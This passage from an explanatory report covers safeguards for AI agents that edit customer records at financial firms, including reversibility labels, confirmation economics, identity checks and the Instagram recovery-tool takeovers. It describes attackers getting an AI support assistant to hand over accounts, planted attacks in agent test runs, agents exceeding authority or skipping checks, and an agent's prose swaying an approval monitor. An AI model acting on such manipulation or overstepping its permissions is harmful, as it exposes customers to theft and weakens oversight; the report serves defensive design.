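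The class of an address change can depend on what another system does with the new address. Suppose an agent replaces a bank customer's address on Monday morning, and on Wednesday the bank's card system posts a renewal card there with a letter that shows the account number. On Monday afternoon all three conditions can hold, since the old address is in the log, the agent can restore it, and no post has gone out. After Wednesday's posting, the bank can block the card and send another, a further step of the kind R2 describes. But if a stranger opens the letter, the disclosure of the account number is R4, because the bank cannot take it back.

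Waghmare and Sufi's rules leave some doubt about this case. The rules put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, but a change that sends a notification as a side effect keeps its own class. A bank could argue that the letter is a side effect and that the address edit is therefore R1. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. A bank can avoid the argument by applying a waiting period to cards and cheques, so that the edit stays restorable for longer.

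Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scale in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that sponsors the project. Their working draft describes a standard record for each agent a financial firm uses, which would state how much the agent does on its own, where it operates, what contains it, and which of twelve classes of action it may take. The right-hand column below applies these classes to account servicing.

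| Class | Rating by Hsu and colleagues | Account-servicing example |
|---|---|---|
| A1, read or retrieve | Not applicable | Look up the address on file |
| A2, analyse or compute | Not applicable | Add up beneficiary shares |
| A3, draft for a person | Fully reversible | Draft a letter for an employee to send |
| A4, recommend or route | Fully reversible | Refer an odd request to the fraud team |
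| A5, write to internal records | Reversible | Replace a postal address |
| A6, submit or commit internally | Semi-reversible | Close a service case |
| A7, communicate externally | Hard to reverse | Email a notice to the customer |
| A8, transact within bounds | Partially reversible | Block a card |
| A9, move funds | Irreversible | Pay out a pension |
| A10, file with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect | Report a suspicious withdrawal |
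| A11, change access or infrastructure | Irreversible and risk-amplifying | Give a carer access to an account |
| A12, delegate or create agents | Amplifying | Pass credentials to another agent |

Hsu and colleagues give updates to customer-relationship software as an example of A5, so an address edit counts as reversible. The edit can be reversed in the customer record, but this classification doesn't account for the card. An ordinary program, not the agent, posts the card two days later, so the agent's list of permitted actions may contain nothing above A5. The proposal partly addresses this. The record it proposes would also note the agent's effect on customers, and where several agents work together, the proposal would classify what they can do in combination. A company can extend this combined classification to ordinary programs that act on an agent's edits.

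The same problem is worse with phone numbers. Replacing one is an A5 write, but if the bank sends login codes to that number, the edit is closer to A11 because it changes who can get into the account. A single "update contact details" tool can therefore make both trivial and dangerous changes. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier, which assigns the classes, handles this by looking at the inputs to a tool call as well as the tool's name. A bank could use the same approach to allow a change of newsletter address but stop a change of phone number.

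In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) use only three labels for actions: reversible, compensable and irreversible. An engineer assigns the label in advance, so the agent cannot choose a convenient one. If the evidence for an action looks somewhat weak, the company's code may let a reversible or compensable action go ahead under monitoring, but it must send an irreversible one to a human reviewer. If evidence or authority is missing, the code stops the action whatever its label.

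Three labels are easier to apply than twelve, but they leave more to the engineer's judgment. An engineer who considers only the database will mark every address edit as reversible. If the bank sends cards to that address, the edit is at best "compensable", and only if the bank learns of the mistake before someone uses the card.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi have done the most testing. They applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. They labelled 333 of the tools R0 and gave the R4 label to 115 of the 203 that change something.

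Their classifier returned the expected class in all 738 checks. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules the classifier follows, so the result shows that the code applies the rules correctly but does not show whether the rules are right.

A human review produced much less agreement. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and settled on ratings for 148. For 139 of these, Sufi approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. Sufi's ratings matched the original labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Waghmare and Sufi say that the matches are not independent agreement and that the match rate of about 51 percent does not measure accuracy. They planned an experiment with three people rating the tools but did not carry it out.

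The review sample included all 31 tools that the original list labelled R1. Sufi kept one at R1 and moved the other 30 to a class for actions that are harder to undo. Because of how Sufi conducted the review, this is weak evidence about any particular tool. But R1 lets an agent make a change first and tell someone afterwards, so a company should try restoring a record under realistic conditions before it relies on that label.

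Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how often different rules would interrupt an agent. They took 2,158 recorded runs from two existing tests of agents, many of them simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a phone company, and worked out where each rule would have required approval. Some runs contained planted attacks, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the attack's success to a particular action. Requiring approval only before severe actions would have stopped nine of the 29, and requiring it before every write action would have stopped 18. Waghmare and Sufi's own rule would have stopped all 29, but it catches the extra 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible data leak.

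Most of the interruptions occurred during harmless work. Across 1,209 runs with no attack, the severe-actions rule would have triggered 1,087 questions, the every-write rule 1,895 and Waghmare and Sufi's rule 1,904. The agent completed its task in 770 harmless runs, and the every-write rule would have interrupted all but 118 of them, or about 85 percent, at least once.

In the simulated banking runs, all three rules would have stopped all six traceable attacks. This suggests that a bank may lose little protection by asking a person to confirm only severe actions. But six cases are too few to be sure, and every recording came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also could not tell whether a person would have approved the harmful actions when asked.

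Hsu and colleagues have no comparable results for their proposal yet. They list the consistency of such classifications as an open research question and plan to test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

### When an approval goes out of date

A label that an engineer assigns in advance cannot reflect what happens to an account afterwards. Bhadane and colleagues, who concentrate on this problem, give the example of an insurer's agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but a revised estimate of $7,200 arrives before the payment goes out, so the approval is no longer valid, although it was when the agent gave it.

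Their remedy is to store each approval with the facts behind it. If one of those facts changes, the code cancels the approval and checks the action again just before it takes effect. A pension scheme could use this against the thefts described earlier. Suppose a member confirms a payout on Monday, someone replaces the phone number on Tuesday, and the scheme is due to pay on Friday. Tuesday's change cancels the approval only if the engineers included the phone number among the stored facts; otherwise, the payment goes ahead.

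Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they wrote themselves. It identified all 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, held 14 of the actions in time, and compensated for the one that had already taken effect. The system they compared it with never rechecks an approval, so it was certain to miss all 15. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that a simpler system that rechecks its rules before each payment could detect many of the same changes. The extra checking also raised the number of actions sent to a person from five to 14, out of 43.

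### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of errors

Confirmation costs something on every change and helps only with the few that are wrong. A company can weigh the two with a simple rule, and ask for confirmation when

p × L × (1 − r) × d > c

Here p is the chance that a change is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong change goes through, and r is the share of that loss that the company later recovers. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong changes that confirmation catches, and c is the cost of asking once, including the customer's time and the trouble caused when honest customers give up.

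The rule compares the average cost of a change with and without confirmation. Without confirmation, the cost is p × L × (1 − r). With confirmation, it is c plus the losses from wrong changes that confirmation misses, p × L × (1 − r) × (1 − d). Asking is worthwhile when it lowers the average cost.

The table compares a low-value edit, changing the address where an insurer sends its customer magazine, with a change of life insurance beneficiary. All the inputs are illustrative.

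| | Magazine address | Beneficiary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a wrong change (p) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Loss from a wrong change (L) | $40 | $100,000 |
| Share recovered (r) | 50% | 20% |
| Share of wrong changes caught (d) | 80% | 60% |
| Cost of asking (c) | $0.50 | $5 |
| **Average loss avoided by asking** | **$0.03** | **$96** |
| **Error rate at which asking breaks even** | **1 in 32** | **1 in 9,600** |

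Asking about the magazine address costs 50 cents and avoids an average loss of three cents, so the agent can make the change alone. Asking about the beneficiary costs $5 and avoids an average loss of $96, so the agent should ask first. Even if the beneficiary loss occurs in 30 years and the company discounts it at 3 percent a year, the avoided loss is about $40, eight times the cost of asking.

The last row shows how accurate the agent would have to be before the company could reasonably stop asking for confirmation. To be 95 percent confident that an agent gets fewer than one beneficiary change in 9,600 wrong, a company would need to check about 29,000 such changes and find no errors. It could not rely on counting complaints, because most of the people harmed would not find out for years.

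Confirmation catches honest mistakes and fraud at different rates, because a thief will confirm a false address. It therefore makes sense to calculate the two rates separately for an address that receives bank cards.

Suppose that one change in 500 is a mistake that loses $200 on average, half of it recoverable, and that one in 5,000 is a fraud that loses $10,000 on average, of which the bank recovers 30 percent. A "yes" typed in the same chat might catch 80 percent of the mistakes and none of the frauds, which saves 16 cents per change. A confirmation sent to a phone number that was on file before the conversation might also catch 70 percent of the frauds, which saves another 98 cents, for a total of $1.14. If each confirmation costs 50 cents, only the one sent to the phone is worth its cost.

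People who approve requests all day may stop reading them and catch fewer errors. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how many errors reviewers catch by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal and blocking it before it takes effect. If reviewers mostly approve requests without checking them, Hsu and colleagues would rate the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

The formula does not account for legal rights. If the law requires a spouse's written consent, the company needs it even when the expected loss is a few cents.

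### A fault that repeats

An average error rate does not show whether errors happen separately or all at once. An agent with an error rate of one in 500 might make occasional, unrelated mistakes, or it might work perfectly for 499 days and get every change wrong on the next, perhaps because a software update swapped two address fields.

At 2,000 changes a day, the first agent makes about four errors daily, and a small team could correct many of them before the next letters go out. The second makes 2,000 errors in a single day, too many for the same team to correct in time. The share of the loss that the company recovers might then fall from 50 percent to almost nothing, which would nearly double the loss from each error. The formula gives both agents the same result because it treats the recovery rate as fixed.

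A trick that persuades the agent once may work again, and a thief can try it on many accounts at the same time.

A cap on the number of changes per hour limits the damage. To set one, the company divides the most it is prepared to lose from a single fault by the number of hours it would need to notice and stop the fault, and then by the unrecovered loss per wrong change. This assumes the worst case, in which every change is wrong. For example, a company that accepts a loss of $60,000, needs 12 hours to notice a fault that starts overnight, and loses $100 on each wrong change would calculate

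$60,000 ÷ (12 × $100) = 50 changes per hour

That cap would be too low for the company with 2,000 changes a day, which averages about 83 an hour. The company could accept a larger loss or detect faults faster. Detecting them within two hours would raise the cap to 300.

By the same calculation, an agent may not make any beneficiary changes alone. With the inputs in the table above, one wrong change costs $80,000 after recoveries, more than the $60,000 the company is prepared to lose.

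The cap has to be in ordinary code that counts changes across all conversations, because the agent in any one conversation cannot see the total. Hsu and colleagues list limits by value, volume and speed in their catalogue of controls. When the agent reaches the cap, further requests can go to staff, so honest customers wait instead of being turned away. The company can also limit the number of changes per account, and stop the agent when several unrelated customers ask for payouts to the same bank account.

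A cap does not stop errors that happen slowly. An agent that makes one wrong change every hour stays far below the cap of 50 but still damages more than 8,700 records in a year, so the company also needs to check samples of ordinary changes.

### The case for giving agents more freedom

Waiting can also harm customers. A bank that hasn't updated a customer's address after a move sends statements to the old home, where strangers may open them. A thief may use a stolen card after the customer reports it, while the bank waits for an employee to act. An agent can act at any hour, and it can help people who find phone calls difficult or cannot spend an hour on hold. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) accepts that agents can widen access to financial tools and support productivity, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. FINRA (2025) says in its annual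 oversight report that agents can automate tasks faster than older methods and possibly at a lower cost.

Human approval is also less reliable than it sounds, because employees mistype addresses and thieves deceive them, as in the Bartnett case. Fatigue and emotional appeals don't affect a check in the code. Shi and DiFranzo add that constant requests for approval lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent, so unnecessary requests can make necessary ones less effective.

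These are good reasons to let agents make low-risk changes alone. They are weaker reasons to let agents change beneficiaries or payout details alone, because a company would first need to show that its agent makes fewer costly errors than its staff on the same kinds of change. Comparing average error rates would still not account for an agent repeating the same fault. The FSB's draft guidance had encouraged firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to The AZB, the FSB dropped this from the final version and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

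FINRA lists seven kinds of risk from AI agents, and most of them apply directly to account changes. Two are the risks mentioned earlier, that agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority. The other five are:

- Agents' reasoning may involve so many steps that the firm cannot trace or explain the outcome.
- Agents may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data.
- A general-purpose agent may lack specialist knowledge, such as the rule that a spouse must sign.
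- A badly designed reward may lead the agent to pursue the wrong result. A company that rewards fast completion, for instance, may get an agent that skips checks.
- The familiar problems of generative AI remain, including bias, invented facts and breaches of privacy.

Ruppert adds that agents lack tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience without writing it down. A clerk who has handled pensions for ten years may find it odd that a 52-year-old wants all her savings at once. An agent needs an instruction or a coded rule to respond to the same warning sign.

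FINRA suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions, but it does not say which changes need a person. It says that its report creates no new legal requirements. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that AI does not change firms' supervisory obligations. The Paypers reports that the FCA takes a similar position in the UK, where a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system.

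A firm that buys an agent may also find it hard to learn what happens when the agent makes a mistake, and will probably have to ask. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37, of where checks take place in six, and of recovery from errors in two. They chose documents with a lot of technical detail, and they caution that companies may have controls they do not publish.

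### A starting set of permissions

A company can enforce its decisions in the code between the tool call and the record. In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed a framework that works this way: the system assesses each proposed action before carrying it out. The framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

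The permissions below apply the five criteria to common changes at a bank, insurer or pension scheme. They assume that the company has already checked the customer's identity and sends a notice after each change. A company with different records or likely losses would set some of the permissions differently. Recent activity on the account also matters. If someone has just replaced the phone number, a request for new payout details needs more than the customer's confirmation, because that confirmation may come from a thief.

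| Change | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language, statement format or magazine address | Agent alone | The loss is small, and neither money nor security messages depend on the change |
| Locking a card that the customer reports stolen | Agent alone | Delay helps the thief, and the bank can unlock the card after a false alarm |
| Postal address that receives cards, PIN letters or cheques | Customer confirmation | The bank can restore the record but cannot recall the post |
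| Phone number or email address that receives codes or reset links | Customer confirmation, through another contact detail already on file | Whoever controls the new detail may pass the next identity check |
| The same details, when the customer has lost access to all of them | Staff approval | The company has no existing contact detail through which the owner could confirm |
| New payee | Customer confirmation | The next payment may be impossible to recover |
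| Bank details for payouts | Customer confirmation | The change redirects money, and the owner may not notice until a payment fails to arrive |
| Bank details for payouts, soon after a change of contact details | Staff approval | The person who confirms may be the thief |
| Beneficiary, where the owner is free to choose | Customer confirmation | The loss can be large, and the error may surface only after the owner's death |
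| Beneficiary, where a spouse or someone else must agree | Staff approval | An employee needs to check the other person's consent, which the owner's confirmation cannot replace |
| Removal of an irrevocable beneficiary who has not consented | Never by agent | The owner has no right to make this change |
| Switching off notices, waiting periods or the agent's own limits | Never by agent | One wrong change would remove the protection from all later ones |

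## Checking who is asking for the change

The permissions above rely on the company having already checked who is asking. In spring 2026, an AI-assisted tool at Instagram let strangers into thousands of accounts because such a check failed. Instagram's owner, Meta, then had to explain the failure to US state attorneys general.

### The Instagram takeovers

The tool was meant to let owners back into their accounts when the normal login no longer worked. Meta calls it High Touch Support in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. A person locked out of Instagram could ask it to send a password-reset link to their email address. The system should have rejected the request if that address differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it did not check this properly and sent reset links to addresses that had no connection with the account. Whoever received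 a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone.

Attackers could exploit the fault for just over six weeks, from April 17 to May 31, according to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) to affected users. Meta says it discovered the problem on May 31 but not what alerted it. Instructions for the attack began to spread on Telegram that day, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), and intruders defaced the Obama White House's dormant account that weekend. It seems likely that Meta learned of the fault from this publicity and not from its own monitoring.

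Meta could have detected the fault earlier by counting reset links sent to addresses that weren't on the account. Even one such link is evidence of a fault, because the system never sends one if the comparison works. The count has to come from separate code, such as a nightly program that compares the links sent with the addresses on file, because the same bug could otherwise hide these links from the count.

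Meta reported 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). In its Nebraska letter, Meta reports 37 affected people in that state. It counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls the number an upper bound because some of these people may have used the tool to recover their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the national total.

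Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, report higher figures from internal Meta documents. Intruders got into 20,000 of the about 34,000 affected accounts, and took over and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 roughly matches the number in Maine. The other 14,000 may be accounts where an attacker reset the password but could not log in, although Isaac and Tan do not break the figure down.

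### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

Meta says that intruders could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, but Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed* reports that attackers bypassed it. Its main evidence is a claim by Jane Manchun Wong, a well-known reverse engineer, that she lost a secondary account with the protection enabled.

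The hackers who published a video of the attack agreed with Meta on this point. They said their method failed on every account with a second factor, according to Krebs on Security, and they had little reason to understate what they could do. Engadget corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) to say that attackers triggered password resets on such accounts but did not take them over. An owner whose password suddenly stops working could easily mistake a reset for a takeover. Wong may also have lost the account in some other way. The evidence favours Meta, but Wong's report remains unexplained.

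Meta left every account with two-factor authentication out of its count, so 20,225 is not an upper bound if attackers got into some of those accounts.

A second factor helped here because the recovery tool replaced only the password, and logging in still required the second factor. That protection would disappear if the same tool could also turn off the second factor or register a new phone for it. Meta lists both password resets and two-factor authentication setup among its support assistant's tasks. A company that offers both needs to check identity separately for each, or a thief could use the assistant to register their own phone.

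### What Meta did afterwards

Meta says that on the day it found the problem, it disabled the tool and cancelled all unused reset links the faulty code had produced. It then required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate and choose new passwords. In its notice, Meta advised them to check their accounts for recent changes to email addresses and phone numbers. Intruders may also have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram ones.

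In the June 5 letter, Meta promised to correct the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems across its platforms. By June 12 it was telling users that it had fixed the bug. Android Authority reported that Telegram users claimed Meta had at first only removed a button from the app and left the tool reachable by other means. Nobody seems to have confirmed this claim. Android Authority also reported new takeovers after Meta had declared the problem solved.

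It is less clear how much Meta switched off. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta decided to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. This may be the tool that Meta told the attorneys general it had disabled, in which case the documents and Meta's statement agree. Meta's product page for the support assistant is undated and does not show whether the Instagram tool has returned.

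### A persuaded chatbot or a missing comparison

In one of the first press reports, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, hackers say that they asked the assistant to change the email address on an account and that it complied. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, said that such AI assistants are as eager to help and as open to persuasion as the human support staff whom thieves have long deceived.

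Meta said in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Its spokesman Andy Stone told reporters that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

The two accounts also differ on what the system did. The press describes an assistant that attached a new email address to the account, while Meta describes a system that sent a reset link to an address it should have rejected. Both could be describing the same events, since the hackers saw only the conversation and Meta could see the code behind it. Each side also has a reason to prefer its version. Meta is building its products around AI, so a bug is less embarrassing for it than a chatbot that is easily tricked, while the chatbot makes a better story for the press.

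The published descriptions show little sign that attackers talked the model into making an exception to a rule, because they mostly just asked. If Meta's explanation is right, a more sceptical model would have helped only if it could see the address on file and compared it with the new one itself. But Meta's defence is narrow. Meta put an AI tool in front of a password reset and relied on a check elsewhere that did not work, so for the account owner the whole system failed.

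The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* claims that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. The thefts from Disberry and Bartnett show that call-centre staff do not always manage this. An automated tool works faster, but for attackers as well as account owners. Meta (2026) advertises that its assistant typically responds in under five seconds, at any hour.

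### Putting the check outside the conversation

Both accounts imply that ordinary code outside the model must compare the request with the company's record and block the write action if they don't match, whatever anyone has said in the conversation.

For a password reset, the company can go further and remove the choice of email address. The reset tool needs only one input, the account to reset. If it has no input for an email address, the code has to take the address from the record, and neither the customer nor the model can supply another one. The agent can still say "I've sent a link to the address we have for you", ideally without reading the address out.

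An email change is harder because the new address has to come from the customer. Here the code needs evidence that the person asking owns the account, and it needs to get that evidence from somewhere other than the chat. A company can build this with a few rules:

- The account number comes from the login session, so the model cannot name a different customer.
- The identity-checking system writes the result of the check. The model can read the result but cannot create or edit it.
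- The result applies to one account and one change, and expires after a few minutes.
- If the identity-checking system is down or returns an error, the code rejects the change.

In the simulated bank in *FraudBench*, by contrast, the agent itself logs the result of the identity check, so a persuaded or careless agent can record a pass for someone who never passed.

Code can also be wrong. In the Instagram case, Meta had intended its system to compare the addresses, but one route to the password reset did not do so properly. Companies often have several routes to the same record, such as the app, the website, the phone system, the staff screen and now the agent, and removing a button from the app closes none of them. If each route has its own copy of the check, an engineer who adds another route can forget to include it. It is safer to put the check in the one piece of code that every route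 must use to change an email address.

### What each kind of proof shows

The code also needs good evidence to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out what counts as such evidence in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025). NIST wrote them for federal agencies' online services, but private companies can choose to follow them.

| Proof | What a pass shows | How it fails |
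|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The person knows certain facts about the owner | Relatives know the answers, and thieves buy them or find them online |
| One-time code | The person can read messages sent to a phone number or inbox | A thief diverts the messages or talks the owner into reading out the code |
| Passkey | The person can unlock a device or account that holds the owner's key | The owner loses every device, or a thief gets into the account that backs up the keys |
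| Identity document with a live photo | The person looks like the holder of a document that seems genuine | Forged documents and faked video; the company may have no verified name to compare |
| Voice | The caller sounds like an earlier recording | Cloned voices; illness and bad phone lines also shut out real owners |

NIST does not accept **knowledge questions** as proof of identity, and every data breach makes them weaker. In the Instagram breach, the intruders could have seen owners' dates of birth and phone numbers, the kind of facts a bank's agent may ask for. An AI agent that can see the right answers while it asks the questions may also give a hint or accept an answer that is only close. To prevent this, the code can compare the answers and give the agent only a pass or fail result.

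How much a **one-time code** proves depends on where it is sent. A code sent to an address that the requester has just supplied shows only that they can read their own email. NIST does not allow email for a login's second factor, partly because a thief may need only a password to open the inbox. It allows text messages but classes them as restricted, so an agency that uses them must assess the risk and offer an alternative. It also advises checking for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code. Even so, Krebs on Security notes that a texted code, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have stopped this attack.

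A **passkey** is a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The owner's device keeps the private key, and the company stores the public one. At login, the company sends a random challenge, the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The company then checks the signature with the public key. The browser or phone ties each passkey to the website that created it, so a fake banking site cannot obtain a signature that works on the real one. The owner also has no code that a caller could trick them into reading out. NIST calls this phishing resistance and requires agencies to offer at least one phishing-resistant option wherever a login needs two factors.

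A passkey does not show that the account owner understands the request. An owner on the phone with a convincing impostor can still unlock their own device and approve a change the impostor suggested.

An **identity document** proves a person's name, which helps only if the company has a reliable name on file. A pension scheme usually does, but a social network may have only a nickname and a picture that doesn't show the user. For remote checks, companies compare the document's photo with a live picture or video of the applicant. NIST expects them to test for masks, replayed images and faked video fed directly into the software.

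A **voice** match alone would not meet NIST's requirements for login. NIST does not treat any biometric as a secret, and allows one only together with a physical authenticator, such as the owner's phone. Voice is convenient for an agent that answers the phone, since the caller is already talking, but software can imitate a voice from a short sample, and people's voices are on social media and in voicemail greetings.

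### A step-up check for a new email address

A bank customer who logged in this morning with a password asks the agent to replace her email address. Because the bank sends password-reset links to her email, this change needs a step-up check.

1. The agent calls the email-change tool with the new address. The code takes the customer number from her login session.
2. The code finds that the bank uses this address for reset links, so it holds the change.
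3. The bank's app opens a separate screen and asks for her passkey. If she has none, the bank sends a one-time code to the phone number on file, but only if that number has not changed in the past 30 days.
4. The bank sends a link to the new address and she opens it. This catches a misspelled address but says nothing about who owns the account, because a thief can open a link in their own inbox too.
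5. The code records which account passed, by what method, when, and for which new address. It makes the change only if the agent's tool call matches that record exactly.

The exact match in the last step guards against mistakes as well as fraud. If the model drops a letter from the address when it calls the tool again, the call no longer matches and the code rejects it.

The 30-day limit in the third step is an example. The limit stops a thief who has just replaced the phone number from using the new number to pass this check.

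The customer should enter the one-time code on the app's own screen, not in the chat. A bank that trains customers to give codes to an assistant makes it easier for criminals posing as the bank to get those codes. Keeping the code out of the chat also keeps it out of the conversation logs.

### When the old phone and email are both gone

Many honest customers cannot pass this check. For example, a customer may have changed his phone number when he moved abroad, and his only email address on file may be from a former employer.

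NIST describes several ways for an owner to regain access to an account. The owner can save recovery codes when opening the account and keep them on paper. The company can send a code to an address it has already verified, including a postal one. The owner can name a recovery contact in advance, a trusted person who receives a code and passes it on. If none of these is available, the company can repeat the identity check it made when the account was opened.

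When an account normally needs two factors, NIST requires the owner to recover it with two recovery codes obtained in different ways, one code plus a remaining login method such as a password, or a repeat of the original identity check. This rule matters because any one route can fail. In the Disberry case, for example, the thief got hold of a PIN that had been posted to the right address.

The company would first ask the man whether he has a passkey on another device, such as a laptop, which would let him log in and make the change himself. If not, it could post a code to his home and also ask for his password. If he has moved house too, he would need to either show a passport and take a live photo or visit a branch, and an employee would decide. The agent can explain these options at midnight and open the case, but it should not have a tool that replaces the contact details of someone who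 is not logged in.

Account recovery is harder for companies that never checked their customers' identity. Meta says it recognizes an owner's usual device and familiar locations, and has added an optional selfie video. A familiar location is weak evidence because everyone in the same town shares it and a thief can fake it. The video is stronger evidence. Biometric Update's *Meta using selfie biometrics to verify authentic Facebook users* reports that Meta began testing this in 2024, comparing the video with the account's profile photos. This can work for a person whose face is on their profile, but not for a business such as a bakery or for the White House account of a former president. Owners of such accounts need a person to look at other evidence, and 404 Media reports that people whose Instagram accounts had been stolen said they had no way to reach one.

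A recovery system can fail by shutting out owners or by letting in thieves, and companies tend to publish figures only about owners. Meta says that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada rose by more than 30 percent in relative terms in 2025, but it doesn't say how often the wrong person got in. A system could raise the success rate by asking for less proof.

To compare the two errors, suppose a company receives 10,000 recovery requests, 100 of them from thieves. All pass rates are illustrative.

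| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Owners who pass | 9,405 of 9,900 (95%) | 8,415 of 9,900 (85%) |
| Thieves who pass | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Owners who need help from staff | 495 | 1,485 |

The strict check stops 35 more thefts than the lenient one and sends 990 more owners to staff. If each of those cases costs $20 to handle, the company pays $19,800, or about $566 for each theft it prevents. That is worth paying to protect a pension, but probably not a newsletter subscription. These figures are based on 100 thieves, but many more will try once instructions for beating the lenient check circulate, as happened with Instagram's tool.

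## Asking a person to confirm the change

Some thieves will pass even a strict identity check, and an agent may mishear an honest customer's new address. Confirmation gives a person a chance to stop either kind of wrong change before it takes effect. Under the permissions set out earlier, that person is usually the customer and sometimes an employee.

### What each approver can catch

| Problem | Customer confirms | One employee approves | Two employees approve |
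|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misheard the house number | Likely to catch it | Will miss it | Will miss it |
| The agent opened the wrong person's record | Catches it if the message identifies the record | May catch it by comparing the chat with the record | Slightly better than one |
| A thief is in the chat | Misses it, unless the message goes to a contact detail the thief doesn't control | May notice odd recent activity | Somewhat better than one |
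| A fraudster on the phone is coaching the real owner | Usually misses it | May catch it by asking the owner why | Somewhat better than one |
| A spouse has not consented | Misses it, or hopes nobody notices | Catches it with the right training | More reliable than one |
| An employee is dishonest | Catches it if the company also asks the customer | Misses it if that employee approves | Catch it unless they collude |

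An employee who cannot tell what the customer meant can call the number that was on file before the request and ask. This is slower than looking at a screen, but it lets an employee who suspects a problem check with the customer, who knows what they meant.

Approval by two employees costs about twice as much as approval by one, and the benefit depends on how independently they work. If each catches 60 percent of frauds and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84 percent, because both miss only 16 percent (40 percent of 40 percent). If both accept the same forged passport, the second check adds nothing. The second employee may also look less carefully because a colleague has already approved the change. To avoid this, the company can hide the first decision from the second employee and give both the original documents instead of one employee's summary. Double approval makes most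 sense for very large payouts and for changes that an employee started.

### What a useful confirmation contains

Suppose a customer is moving to 15 Mill Lane. The agent repeats this address correctly in the chat but puts 50 Mill Lane in the tool call. If the agent also writes the confirmation question, the customer says yes to number 15 and the code saves number 50. To prevent this, the confirmation has to come from the system that holds the record:

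1. The agent calls the address tool, and the code holds the change without saving it.
2. The code reads the current address from the record and displays it next to the held one, in a fixed template that the model cannot edit.
3. The customer presses a button on that screen. A "yes" typed in the chat does not count.
4. The code checks that the account, the old value and the new value still match what the screen displayed, and then saves the change. If anything differs, or if more than ten minutes have passed, it asks again.

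The old value is part of the match because someone else, such as a branch employee, may have changed the record in the meantime.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that a system that acts may also write the explanation that justifies its action. Only four of the 63 documents they reviewed clearly described an independent check. Anthropic had a similar worry about Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. This checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's prose, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the tools' results, the checker did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. The test involved an AI model rather than customers, but persuasive wording from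 an agent could mislead a person too.

The screen should also state the consequence of the change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files and attributes 31 of them to approval prompts that displayed a technical command instead of its effect on the files. The prompt "Update beneficiary record?" has the same fault. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permission, suggests that the prompt should also indicate whether the user can undo the action.

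Each screen should ask for one decision, because a new payout account listed below a new address is easy to overlook. Beneficiary shares are an exception and should be confirmed together, since they have to total 100 percent.

**A poor confirmation.** Take the earlier case of the owner whose two children disappeared from the record when an agent corrected his wife's name. The agent writes:

> I've fixed Catherine's name on your life policy. Shall I save everything?

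The owner says yes. The message describes what he asked for, and he has no way of knowing that "everything" includes removing his children.

**A good confirmation.** The insurer's system displays this instead:

> **Change the beneficiaries of your life policy ending 4471**
>
> | | On file now | If you confirm |
> |---|---|---|
> | First in line | Katherine Moss, wife, 100% | Catherine Moss, wife, 100% |
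> | Backups | Daniel Moss, son, 50%; Ruth Moss, daughter, 50% | **None (2 people removed)** |
>
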